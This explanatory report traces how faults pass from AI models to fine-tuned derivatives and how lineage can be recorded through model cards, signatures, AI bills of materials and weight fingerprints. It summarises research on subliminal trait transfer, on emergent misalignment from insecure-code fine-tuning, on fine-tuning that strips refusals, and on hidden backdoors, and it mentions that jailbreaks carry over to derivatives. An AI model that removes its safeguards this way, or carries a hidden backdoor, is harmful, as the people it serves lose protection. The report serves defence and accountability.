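In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence on instructions. One of their Qwen students named wolves 50.4% of the time with the default instruction and 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% before training. The weights were the same in both tests, so a result under one set of instructions may not apply to a product that uses another.

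They also question how general the effect is. It appeared when they used LoRA, a popular and cheap form of fine-tuning, but not when they trained all the weights. LoRA leaves the original weights $W_0$ fixed and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ limits how complex the added change can be, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and weaker at lower and higher ones. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is fragile, which is a good reason not to assume that every trait transfers. Their conclusion is less reassuring for products fine-tuned with LoRA.

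An inherited trait can also change form. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) compared teacher models told to love cats with teacher models told to hate them. When asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-hating teachers named a cat in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of the cat-loving teachers and 8% for the original model. With the colour crimson, students did pick up the teacher's attitude. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often picked up traits related to the teacher's. Someone checking Birch for Alder's age penalty should therefore also check for other forms of bias, such as penalising early graduation dates or unfairly favouring older applicants.

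### Faults that the parent lacked

A derivative can also be dangerous when its parent was not. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. When they fine-tuned the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not develop the problem, which suggests that the content of the training data caused it, rather than fine-tuning itself.

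Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, ran a broader test with 8 open-weight models and 13 training datasets known to cause this effect. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including discrimination and deception, on questions outside the subject of the training. Versions trained on the same prompts with good answers showed almost no bad behaviour. Fine-tunes with almost the same overall rate of bad answers could have quite different faults, so a registry entry that gave only an overall safety score would be of little use to an employer worried about discrimination.

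Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards without adding a new fault. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes an experiment by Lermen and Rogers-Smith, who cheaply fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mixtral models on harmful examples. The original models refused every unsafe request in the test, but the altered models refused only about 1%. Fine-tuning on harmless general-purpose data also weakened the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, but less severely.

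Medical models derived from the same family can differ widely in safety. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,100 dangerous medical questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of them, while three medical models from the same Llama 3.1 8B family gave unsafe answers to 4.8%, 23.9% and 61.2%. Their makers used different data and methods, so the comparison does not show which choices made the models less safe. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) compares two medical models directly with the Qwen3 models their developer built them from. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the smaller model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the larger.

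The model with the 61.2% rate belongs to the UltraMedical line. Yet *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), which tested models for controlling a robot that assists patients, found that UltraMedical fine-tuning consistently improved safety, while three other medical lines became less safe. The two studies tested different tasks and may not have used the same model versions. Still, passing one safety test does not show that a model is free of a different fault.

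A bad finding against a parent model is therefore a reason to suspect its derivatives, but a good record is not a reason to trust them, because fine-tuning may have introduced a fault. A finding against a derivative does not automatically count against its parent. If Alder treats older applicants fairly and Birch does not, the US vendor's fine-tuning probably caused the difference.

### Presumption, re-test or ban

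A ban on every derivative of a harmful model would be too broad, because derivatives don't always keep the harmful trait. Owl mentions fell by almost four-fifths over ten generations, one of three model families barely picked up traits, and some fine-tuning makes models safer. A ban would also remove the incentive to repair a model, since the repaired version would be banned too.

A finding against a model should be presumed to apply to its derivatives until a re-test shows otherwise. Recommending a re-test without attaching any consequence would be too weak because, as hospitals have shown, an organisation that earns money from a suspect has a reason not to investigate. The vendor should have to run or pay for the test, since it has the weights and profits from the product, but an outsider should be able to repeat it.

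Such a rule could accept weaker evidence of descent than Cisco does. Cisco's default of "independent" makes sense when a mistake would mean a false accusation, but a mistaken re-test of Birch would take only some of the vendor's time and computing power. Chang and colleagues likewise suggest that a close technical match could prompt further inquiry without settling a model's ancestry.

The re-test should repeat the original test, cover related traits, use the same instructions as the product, and include enough cases to detect infrequent failures. If age made Birch reverse its ranking in one of every hundred pairs of otherwise identical applicants, a test of 300 pairs would still have about a 5% chance ($0.99^{300}$) of finding no reversals.

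Deliberate backdoors need a stricter rule. A tester who does not know the trigger could run thousands of questions without setting it off, so a clean result would be weak evidence of safety. If a model descends from one with a known backdoor, an authority could reasonably ban it from sensitive work, such as handling passwords or medical records, until someone shows that the backdoor is gone.

In the invented chain, Birch descends from Alder. The researchers tested Alder directly, so the age penalty probably comes from Alder's weights, but no one knows whether Birch inherited it. The finding should therefore count provisionally against Birch, and against Cedar for as long as Cedar runs on Birch. To check, the US vendor would have to run the researchers' paired CVs through Birch, and the European firm would have to run them through Cedar with its real instructions, which could hide the penalty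 or make it worse. If Birch passed and Cedar failed, the firm would need to examine what it had added. If the firm had already replaced Birch with an unrelated model, the finding would no longer count against Cedar, but the woman in Lyon would still need to know which model had ranked her.

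## What developers record about a model's origin

People can apply a finding about Alder to Birch only if they know that Birch came from Alder. The US vendor knows this, so the easiest solution is for the vendor to write it down. In a provenance record, someone who claims to know states where a model came from and what people did to it. Such records range from a web page that the uploader can edit at any time to a cryptographic signature that is very hard to forge.

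### Model cards and family trees

A model card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to explain what it is for, what data went into it and how it performed in tests. On Hugging Face, the card can include a "base model" field, where the uploader names the model they started from. If the vendor uploaded Birch and entered Alder in that field, Alder's page would list Birch as a derivative, and anyone who had read about the age penalty could find it there.

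Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, used these entries to map part of the site. Each model is a point, and an arrow runs from parent to child, labelled with the change made, such as fine-tuning or quantisation. The map covers about 63,000 models in 28 unconnected groups, and the main group of language models holds almost a third of the models. They suggest that when a model has a known bias, people could follow the arrows to its descendants. An authority could use the same method to list products to re-test.

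Developers had named a parent model for fewer than 30% of the models on Hugging Face, which at the time of the count held more than 1.5 million and was gaining over 100,000 a month. Horwitz and colleagues put the share with no model card at over 50% in one passage and over 60% in another. Developers reported accuracy for fewer than 15% of models and gave licence details for only 8%.

Some models list no parent because they were trained from scratch, and many uploads are experiments that nobody will ever sell. But Horwitz and colleagues found that many of the site's most popular models also lack key details such as their lineage or training data. A year earlier, when Hugging Face was passing a million models, *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) also concluded that most were too poorly documented to establish their origin. The site has since passed 2 million, so the exact shares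 may have changed. These counts exclude models that companies keep private, and a vendor like Birch's might never upload its product.

Even a completed field may be false, because often nobody checks these claims, as Cisco points out. An uploader could name a famous model as the parent to attract attention, which would put a harmless product on the wrong re-test list.

### Why one changed weight breaks a hash

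SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit code, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same code, but changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the code. In standard computer text, "Hello" and "hello" differ by one bit, but their SHA-256 codes begin 185f8db3 and 2cf24dba.

Changing one of Alder's billions of weights, or saving the same weights in a different file format, therefore gives the file a code that looks nothing like the old one. An investigator who gets two different codes cannot tell whether the files differ by one weight or have nothing in common.

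Matching hashes are very strong evidence that two files are identical, because the chance that different files share a 256-bit hash by accident is negligible. Hashes can so identify a renamed model, but not one that has also been fine-tuned.

### Signing a model and checking the signature

A hash does not identify the publisher. Someone who breaks into a download site and replaces a model can also replace the hash listed beside it. A digital signature deals with this by linking the hash to a secret that only the publisher has. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, publishes a tool for signing models this way. If Alder's developer used it, the process would go roughly as follows:

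1. The developer creates a pair of linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the other.
2. The software hashes every file in the release, since a large model usually comes in many files, and puts the file names and hashes in a list called a manifest, $m$.
3. The software hashes the manifest and uses the private key to compute a signature, $s=\text{Sign}(k_{\text{private}},H(m))$.
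4. The developer publishes the weights, the manifest and the signature.
5. A customer who downloads the model hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest. A file that someone altered after the signing will not match.
6. The customer runs $\text{Verify}(k_{\text{public}},H(m),s)$, which succeeds only if someone used the private key to sign exactly this manifest.
7. The customer confirms that the public key really belongs to Alder's developer, for example through a company that checks identities and issues certificates.

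If every check succeeds and nobody has stolen the private key or broken the cryptography, the customer has exactly the files that Alder's developer signed.

A manifest can also contain statements about a model's history. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), best known for its standard for recording the origin of photos and videos, explains how in its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*. The developer signs a manifest that can include the model's name, type and hash, along with its "ingredients". A fine-tuned model has two ingredients, the base model and the fine-tuning data, so Birch's manifest would list Alder and the vendor's collection of CVs. C2PA also encourages developers to record intermediate versions so that people can trace later releases to a shared ancestor.

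The list is harder to interpret for models fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that uses less compute and leaves the original weights fixed. LoRA produces a small file, called an adapter, that works only with the base model. C2PA lets a developer present the pair as one fine-tuned model or as two models working together. If the developer presents them as one, a reader has to know how adapters work to realise that the base model is still running.

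Birch's customers need to know about Alder, and C2PA's format lets the vendor name it in the manifest, but the vendor decides whether to do so. If the vendor leaves Alder out and signs the manifest, the European firm's checks of the files and the signature will still pass. Those checks test whether anyone changed the manifest after the vendor signed it, not whether it was true when signed.

Listing Alder's hash as an ingredient would not prove that a model descends from it either. Alder is public, so anyone can calculate its hash and claim it as a parent. To test the claim, someone would have to compare the two models' weights or have reliable evidence of how the model was trained. C2PA allows developers to add an attestation, which identifies the software and devices that produced the model. The attestation could help if it also covered the weights at the start of training.

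Signatures are still useful for accountability. A vendor could quietly edit a model card, but if it signs a false history, it will find it harder to deny later that it made the claim. A signed hash also identifies the exact file to which a test result applies. If Birch passed the age test, the testers could publish its hash, and the European firm could confirm that it had the same file. But nobody can infer much from a missing signature while signing is optional, and a person who copies a model can leave out the signature.

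### How Composer 2's origin came out

Anysphere, a US company, did what Birch's vendor does in the example when it released Composer 2, a model for its coding platform Cursor, on 19 March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *AI Coding Startup Cursor Plans New Model to Rival Anthropic* (2026) described the launch as a bid to keep pace with Anthropic and OpenAI. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2* credited the model's improvement to "our first continued pretraining run", followed by reinforcement learning. Continued pretraining gives an existing model more of the broad training that comes before fine-tuning for particular tasks. A specialist could therefore guess that Anysphere had started from another model, but not which one.

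A developer who posts as Fynn found out within hours. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, Fynn ran Cursor's requests through a proxy, a program that sits between an application and its server and displays the traffic. One request contained the model's internal name, `kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`, which Fynn wrote should at least have been changed. Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January, and "rl" is a common abbreviation for reinforcement learning.

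The discovery depended on Anysphere leaving a revealing name where a customer could read it, not on a model card, hash or signature. Anysphere had blocked this kind of interception for the previous model, Composer 1.5, and soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well. The name was not proof, since a company can call a file anything it likes, and firm evidence came only when Anysphere confirmed the connection.

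Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Anysphere, said that about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base and the rest into Anysphere's own training. Despite this extra training, Composer 2 is still a direct descendant of Kimi K2.5 under Cisco's definition, and the share of computing power does not show which of Kimi's faults survived. Co-founder Aman Sanger said it was "a miss to not mention the Kimi base".

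In a statement of 20 March, Moonshot congratulated the Cursor team and said it was "proud to see Kimi-k2.5 provide the foundation" (reproduced in Willison, 2026). It added that Cursor had access to the model through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, as part of "an authorized commercial partnership".

The public licence for Kimi K2.5 added one condition to the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and sell software with very few restrictions. According to a comment quoting the licence in *Kimi Released Kimi K2.5, Open-Source Visual SOTA-Agentic Model*, a commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to "prominently display" the name Kimi K2.5 in its user interface. The condition also applied to products built on derivatives. Willison (2026) recounts in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that Moonshot had introduced it with an earlier model in July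 2025.

Cursor's revenue had reached an annual rate of $2 billion in February 2026, or about $167 million a month, according to *Cursor Ships Composer 2*. This was more than eight times the threshold, so VentureBeat suggested that Anysphere may not have met the attribution requirement at first. That is plausible, but Moonshot's statement did not make clear whether the partnership had replaced that part of the public licence. If it had, Anysphere may not have been required to give any attribution.

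Anysphere later corrected the record, but not everywhere. Rush named Kimi K2.5 as the base and thanked its developers in *A technical report on Composer 2*, which introduced the Cursor Research Team's detailed account of the training, *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Anysphere has since added a mention of the technical report to the launch announcement, but the announcement still does not name Kimi. Cursor named the base of the next version, Composer 2.5, on the product page.

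On 29 April the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) wrote to Anysphere's chief executive. They asked for internal messages about whether and when to tell users, customers, investors or regulators where the model came from. They also asked for any tests for backdoors in the Chinese models that Cursor used, or the reasons for not running any. Finally, they asked what the company was doing to disclose the "full provenance" of every model in its products.

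The committees published their findings on 20 November, after SpaceX had bought Cursor. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) quotes their conclusion that the Kimi connection "became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model". Anysphere had told the committees that it "plans to explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk. Constantin (2026), in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*, notes that the statement included no decision or timetable.

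Composer 2 is a case of late disclosure; no one has shown that the model is harmful. Bot Mutiny read roughly the first 20 of the committees' 50 pages and found no allegation in them that Anysphere, Airbnb or DoorDash had broken the law. But Cursor had more than a million daily users and 50,000 business customers. If researchers had reported a serious fault in Kimi K2.5 on the day Composer 2 launched, those customers would have had no reason to think it concerned them.

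A record that names Kimi may still not give Composer 2's full lineage. The committees' letter cited accusations by American AI companies that Moonshot and two other Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill capabilities from American models. If Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 that way, Composer 2 also descends from one or more American models under Cisco's definition. Anysphere could not have recorded that unless Moonshot had told it.

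### Why a company might keep quiet

Composer 2 suggests that trade secrecy, though the most respectable reason for not naming a base model, is a fairly weak one. Anysphere eventually named the base model and described its training method while withholding other details. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the further training data for Composer 2.5 as undisclosed. A rival who learns that a product was built on Kimi K2.5 has a useful hint, but still lacks the data and the months of work that followed.

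Prestige probably matters more. VentureBeat infers that Anysphere did not disclose its Chinese base model partly because investors valued it at nearly $30 billion as an AI research company, and partly because using a Chinese model was politically awkward. Anysphere has called the omission a mistake and has not confirmed either motive, but both would apply to many other companies. Neither is a good reason to keep customers uninformed.

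Moonshot's licence condition gives a large company a legal reason to name the base model. But a company that has already broken a licence has a reason to hide the base model, since naming it would reveal the breach. Such a company is therefore less likely to fill in a voluntary field.

The hardest problem may be political. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees recommended a standard for recording where models come from and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the Trump administration is also considering whether to make US companies publicly disclose their use of Chinese models. If both the ban and the disclosure rule took effect, a contractor that disclosed a Chinese base model would lose the work, while one that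 lied would keep it unless somebody checked. A disclosure rule therefore needs a way to verify the answers. It should also require the exact model and version, because an employer worried about age bias learns almost nothing from the developer's nationality.

Developers also have a security reason not to name the base model. Jailbreaks written for a base model can work on its fine-tuned versions, so naming it shows attackers where to start. But the number of popular open-weight models is limited, and a determined attacker can try jailbreaks for each of them. A customer who does not know the base model has no comparable way to find out which published faults to worry about.

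On balance, companies should disclose the parent model's name and version, even if they keep the rest of the training secret. Where publishing this would do real damage, a company could tell its customers and the relevant authority in confidence. Those recipients would then have to watch for findings against the parent model, since the public could not.

In the invented chain, the woman in Lyon depends on what the US vendor chose to write. If the vendor names Alder in a signed manifest and supplies the manifest with Birch, the European firm can look up Alder and find the age penalty before it sells Cedar. If the vendor presents Birch as its own work, the files and signature will still pass every check. A signature from Alder's developer would not help, because it covers only the original files. In either case, the woman cannot check anything herself, because she has neither the files nor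 the manifest.

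## Bills of materials for AI systems

Even if the US vendor truthfully names Alder in Birch's manifest, the European firm benefits only if someone there thinks to check the manifest when the age finding comes out. A large company may use hundreds of models and thousands of other pieces of software, so it needs records that a computer can search. The software industry already has such a record, the software bill of materials (SBOM). The term comes from manufacturing, where a bill of materials lists the parts of a product.

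The US cybersecurity agency CISA and 17 partner organisations describe a software bill of materials (SBOM) as "a nested inventory, a list of ingredients" in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). For each component, the list gives a name, version, producer, licence, hash and at least one identifier. It should also cover the components that are often contained within other components.

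### Searching for a faulty part

In December 2021 a severe flaw became public in Log4j, a free component that Java programs use to log events. If an attacker sent a server specially written text and Log4j recorded it, the attacker could run their own code on that server. Log4j was in a vast number of products, often because a programmer had used another component that contained it, so many companies could not tell whether they were affected.

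A company with an SBOM for each product could have searched them for the vulnerable versions of Log4j, started patching, and ruled out products that were not affected. CISA wants SBOMs to be complete enough that a customer can conclude a new flaw does not affect a product if the flawed component is not listed.

Alder would be harder to find than Log4j. A product that uses Log4j contains it as a separate part and doesn't work without it. Birch's vendor made Birch by changing Alder's weights, and Birch runs without a copy of Alder. An ordinary parts list for Birch could be complete and accurate without mentioning Alder, so the list also has to include the models Birch was derived from.

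CISA's guidance, published on 29 July, does not clearly require this. It defines a dependency as a relationship in which one component "is necessary for the operation of the other", and Birch does not need Alder to operate. It also lets authors leave out files that are not code, and a vendor could argue that weights are only numbers. CISA does suggest listing copied code as a dependency, so a careful vendor might treat copied weights the same way. For AI-specific entries, CISA refers readers to guidance that the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies published in May.

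### The G7's minimum elements

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements* on 12 May 2026. It had outlined the idea a year earlier in the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The 2026 document sorts the entries into seven clusters:

- Metadata covers the list itself, including its author, date and signature, and how the components relate to each other.
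- System-level properties cover the whole product, including its name, its components and how data moves between them.
- Models covers each model's name, producer, hash, training, licence and known limitations.
- Dataset properties cover the source, content and sensitivity of the data.
- Infrastructure covers the software and hardware that the system runs on.
- Security properties cover protective measures, certifications and links to known vulnerabilities.
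- Key performance indicators cover security test results and operating figures such as uptime.

Only a few of these entries would help someone trace a finding from Alder to Cedar. An honest vendor and an honest European firm might fill them in like this:

| Entry | Birch's list, by the US vendor | Cedar's list, by the European firm |
|---|---|---|
| Name and alternate names | Birch, plus any earlier or foreign names | Cedar, plus any other names it sells under |
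| Model identifier | `pkg:generic/birch@1.0` | The same identifier, for the model inside Cedar |
| Producer | The US vendor and Alder's developer | The European firm for Cedar; the other two for Birch |
| Model hash | SHA-256 code of Birch's weights | The same code, which the firm recomputes from its copy |
| Dependency relationship | Birch is largely derived from Alder | Cedar includes Birch |
| Lineage, within "model description" | Fine-tuned from Alder 1.0 on a collection of CVs | The same text, copied from Birch's list |

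Alternate names let a customer who knows Birch by an old name find it. The identifier helps software find it too, since software has trouble matching variant spellings and telling apart two products with the same name.

The G7 group allows several producers for one model and suggests naming both the companies that originally trained it and those that fine-tuned it. Alder's developer would therefore appear in Birch's entry. But CISA's general guidance allows only one producer per component, and a vendor that followed it would name only itself. The G7 group intended its elements to supplement the general ones, so the agencies will need to settle which rule applies to models.

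The dependency entry is the most useful for tracking. The G7 definition is broader than CISA's because it also covers a component "largely derived from" another. If both lists were complete, the European firm could search for Alder and learn that Birch was derived from it and that Cedar includes Birch. The firm could then run the researchers' paired CVs through Cedar the same day.

### Gaps in the G7 list

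The G7 elements are voluntary, so neither company has to produce a list. A company that produces one may enter a model's hash as unknown if it does not have the file. This exception is reasonable, but it will affect many products. If the US vendor offered Birch only through an API, the European firm would have to take the vendor's word for which version Cedar was using.

Lineage is only one part of the "model description" entry, which also covers capabilities and limitations. The group gives the predecessor used for fine-tuning or distillation as an example of what to include but sets no format, so a vendor could write only that it had "adapted a leading open model". A person might follow this up, but software searching for Alder would miss it. The dependency entry is easier for software to follow, but the group's example is adapted software, so some vendors may not realise that the entry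 also applies to fine-tuned models.

The list also has no obvious place for the age penalty. Its "vulnerability referencing" entry links to databases of weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, but the penalty makes rankings unfair without any attack. The performance cluster covers security and reliability, not discrimination. A vendor could describe the penalty as a known limitation, but would have little reason to. A buyer should therefore use the list to find out which model a product came from, and look elsewhere for that model's record.

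The drafters considered an entry for how much a system decides on its own but left it out, noting that countries may handle autonomy differently, such as through safety rules. The omission matters for Cedar because an age penalty would probably do more damage if Cedar rejected people by itself than if a recruiter read every application. There is also no entry for the operator's instructions to a model, although these can hide a fault or bring it out.

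The dataset cluster is better in this respect because its provenance entry covers the methods used to create synthetic data. A vendor could record which model wrote the training examples and under what instructions. That would help investigators look for traits that passed from one model to another through apparently unrelated data.

The G7 group says a list is not sufficient and recommends connecting it to tools such as vulnerability scanners, which check the listed components against published flaws. A scanner could flag Alder only if someone published the finding about it in a form that software could match to Alder's identifier.

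Software companies also issue machine-readable notices about whether a known flaw affects a particular product, because a product can contain a faulty component without being at risk. Similar notices would suit AI models, since a derivative may or may not inherit its parent's fault. If Birch passed a re-test for the age penalty, the vendor could publish the result as a notice.

### How SPDX and CycloneDX encode a model

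The G7 group specifies what a list should contain, but not how to write it as a file. The two most widely used formats are CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation.

CycloneDX has a component type for machine-learning models and a "pedigree" field for their ancestors. Following the example in CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards*, Birch's entry might include:

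```
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "Birch",
  "version": "1.0",
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [
      {
        "type": "machine-learning-model",
        "name": "Alder",
        "version": "1.0"
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

Alder's entry can link to its own bill of materials, so a reader could trace the lineage further back. The pedigree field can also record variants whose exact relationship is unknown, according to *SBoM.CycloneDX.V17.Pedigree*, the documentation for mix_sbom, a software library that uses the format. A vendor could record the age penalty in CycloneDX's section for fairness assessments, which has machine-readable fields for the group at risk, the harm and the steps taken to reduce it. Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) made this version of CycloneDX a formal standard.

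SPDX represents a product as a network of items joined by labelled relationships. The label "descendantOf" means that one item has the same lineage as another but a later date, according to *Individual*, an entry in SPDX's version 2 vocabulary. Birch could therefore have a "descendantOf" link to Alder.

Version 3.0 of the SPDX standard, released in April 2024, added fields for AI models and datasets. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) reports that a working group considered 103 candidate fields and kept 36. The group put ease of adoption ahead of completeness and made only a few of the fields compulsory. Before the release, the researchers asked ten practitioners what an AI bill of materials should contain. One executive called the traceability of AI systems "a general mystery across the industry". The practitioners suggested including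 data lineage, but none suggested model lineage.

An author can also produce an SPDX entry that lists no ancestor. A minimal example from the SPDX AI Working Group records how much energy a model uses but not whether it came from another model. The next version, 3.1, may make relationships easier to describe. Bennet (2026) reports in *What's new in SPDX 3.1* that the first draft of 3.1, released in January 2026, increased the relationship types from 59 to 76, and that the second should address the security of AI agents. SPDX's *News & Announcements* listed no final version by 12 October.

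### How complete the lists are

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, tested how much of a bill of materials they could fill in from what developers publish. They took the 97,940 models on Hugging Face with more than 100 downloads and used an OWASP tool to generate a list for each. The tool gives every list a score out of 100:

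$$\text{score}=P\sum_{i=1}^{5}W_i\frac{f_i}{n_i}$$

Here $f_i$ is the number of filled fields in category $i$, $n_i$ is the total number of fields in that category, and $W_i$ is the category's weight. Information from the model card counts for 30 points, links to outside sources for 10, and the other three categories for 20 each. $P$ lowers the score if important fields are missing.

The mean score was 54.31, and no list scored above 68.7. About 73% of the lists gave a licence, 39% named a dataset and 10% included a safety-risk assessment. Nearly all had a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

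The tool may have caused some of these gaps. For example, none of the lists gave the model's intended use, and it seems unlikely that every developer had left it out. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the way the tool extracts information may affect which fields appear.

A high score would not show that a bill of materials is useful for tracking, because the study's results include no field for a model's ancestor and a false entry earns as many points as a true one. Many of the top-scoring lists were for compressed copies of well-known models such as Llama and Qwen, so a derivative can have a relatively complete list.

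The study also does not show how many companies issue AI bills of materials, because the researchers generated the lists themselves. There seem to be no published figures on how many companies issue them, or on how often the entries are correct.

Automation can fill in part of a bill of materials. Rajbahadur and colleagues describe a 2024 trial at a large multinational software company, where automated searches could fill 40% of the fields for models from other developers. Someone would have to ask the supplier for the rest or leave them blank. *AIGen* (2026) presents a tool that drafts SPDX lists partly with a language model, though its developers have not yet tested it in industry. A language model might fill a gap with a plausible guess, and listing the wrong ancestor model could be worse than leaving the field blank because it would send investigators to the wrong model.

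### Whether buyers should require them

Voluntary guidance can become binding in practice if large customers adopt it. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that guidance from CISA and the G7 often influences procurement rules and supplier questionnaires. If governments and large employers refused to buy recruitment software without a bill of materials, the US vendor would have a commercial reason to name Alder.

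Laws already require ordinary SBOMs for some products. Since March 2023, US law has required companies seeking approval for certain medical devices with software to supply one, and the Food and Drug Administration may refuse an application if the list is inadequate. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation. But an SBOM that satisfies these laws might still omit the earlier model from which an AI model was derived.

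In the US, by contrast, the White House budget office stopped requiring software suppliers to attest to their security practices in January 2026, and let government agencies decide what to ask suppliers for based on risk.

One objection to a procurement rule is the extra work. A machine-learning engineer at a startup told Rajbahadur and colleagues that documentation is usually a low priority there, although the engineer then spends a lot of time explaining undocumented work. Updates add to the work. CISA wants a new list for each version of a product, but concedes that online services change so often that this could overwhelm both the supplier and the customer. A buyer could reduce the work by requiring only the parent model's name, version and identifier, the hash of any file it receives, and a notice whenever the model changes.

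Companies also object to revealing sensitive information. The US Commerce Department proposed that makers of internet-connected cars file a bill of materials every year, but dropped the idea after commenters raised concerns about confidentiality. The companies must instead keep evidence that they have checked their supply chains and provide it on request. This would work poorly for AI models, because an authority that read about Alder would have no reason to ask for Birch's records. CISA's guidance would partly help, because under it a bill of materials should state whether missing information is unknown or withheld. If a vendor marked Birch's parent as withheld, a buyer would know to ask about it.

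The most serious objection is that some vendors would lie. CISA's guidance excludes checks of a list's accuracy, and signing a list does not make it accurate. Customers can use analysis tools to look for unlisted components in ordinary software, but to check a model they would need to compare its weights with those of the suspected parent. A contract would still help, because if a vendor promised an accurate list and left out Alder, the buyer could seek compensation for the breach. On balance, buyers should require a short list and reserve the right to have someone check it.

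In the invented chain, the employer in Lyon could make a bill of materials a condition of buying Cedar. When the age finding came out, it could search the list for Alder and ask the European firm for a re-test. If it bought Cedar without that condition, the G7 guidance would not oblige the European firm to provide a list. The woman whom Cedar ranked near the bottom is not a customer of either company, and the guidance gives her no right to see the list even if the employer has one.

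## Identifying a model from its weights

If the US vendor leaves Alder out of Birch's paperwork, anyone who has both models can still compare their weights. Fine-tuning completely changes a model file's hash but usually changes each weight only slightly. Birch's weights should therefore be far more similar to Alder's than to those of a separately trained model. Researchers use the term "fingerprint" for a measurable trait that reveals such a relationship.

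### Why weights reveal descent

Developers set a new model's weights to random numbers before training. A vast number of sets of weights would fit the training examples about equally well, and the random start helps determine which one training reaches. Two companies that train the same design from scratch therefore get weights that have almost no resemblance when compared position by position, even if the models behave alike. Fine-tuning starts from the parent model's trained weights and usually involves far less training, so most weights stay close to their original values.

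The most direct fingerprint is cosine similarity. Write one model's weights in a fixed order as a long list $a$, and the other's in the same order as a list $b$. Then

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{d}a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{d}a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{d}b_i^2}}$$

where $d$ is the number of weights. The result is 1 if the lists are identical, 0 if they have no overall tendency to agree, and −1 if every weight in one list is the negative of its counterpart.

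If both lists are random and independent, with an average of zero, about half the products $a_ib_i$ are positive and half are negative, so they mostly cancel and the cosine is near 0. If we scale both lists to length 1 and rotate the axes so that $b$ lies along the first one, the cosine is the first coordinate of $a$. The squares of $a$'s $d$ coordinates add up to 1, and if $a$ points in a random direction, each square averages $1/d$. The cosine's typical distance from zero, its standard deviation, is therefore $1/\sqrt{d}$. With three weights that is 0.58, so a high score could easily be a coincidence. With a million weights it is 0.001, so a cosine of 0.01 would be ten standard deviations from zero.

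Suppose $b$ is a fine-tuned version of $a$, and fine-tuning added a change whose length is a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the length of $a$. If the change points in a direction unrelated to $a$, the cosine between $a$ and $b$ is $1/\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}$, so a 10% change still gives 0.995.

Measurements on real models show the same pattern. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama 2 with six models that developers had made by training it further. The cosine was 0.998 after 5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of extra training, 0.93 after 13 billion and 0.51 after 700 billion. Even the last figure is far above the average of 0.034 for unrelated models.

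That average is small, but much larger than the formula's value of $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is about 0.00001 for a model with 7 billion weights. Real weights are not purely random, and some groups of them probably follow similar patterns in every model, whoever trained it. The threshold for calling two models related should therefore come from measurements of many unrelated pairs, not from the formula.

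An investigator can calculate a cosine without downloading a whole model. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) presents a free tool that reads about half a million weights of each type, always from the same positions. For a model with 7 billion weights, the tool downloads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes, and takes about two minutes. In one test, a quantised copy of a Mistral model had a cosine of 0.998 with its parent and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape.

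### When the shapes no longer match

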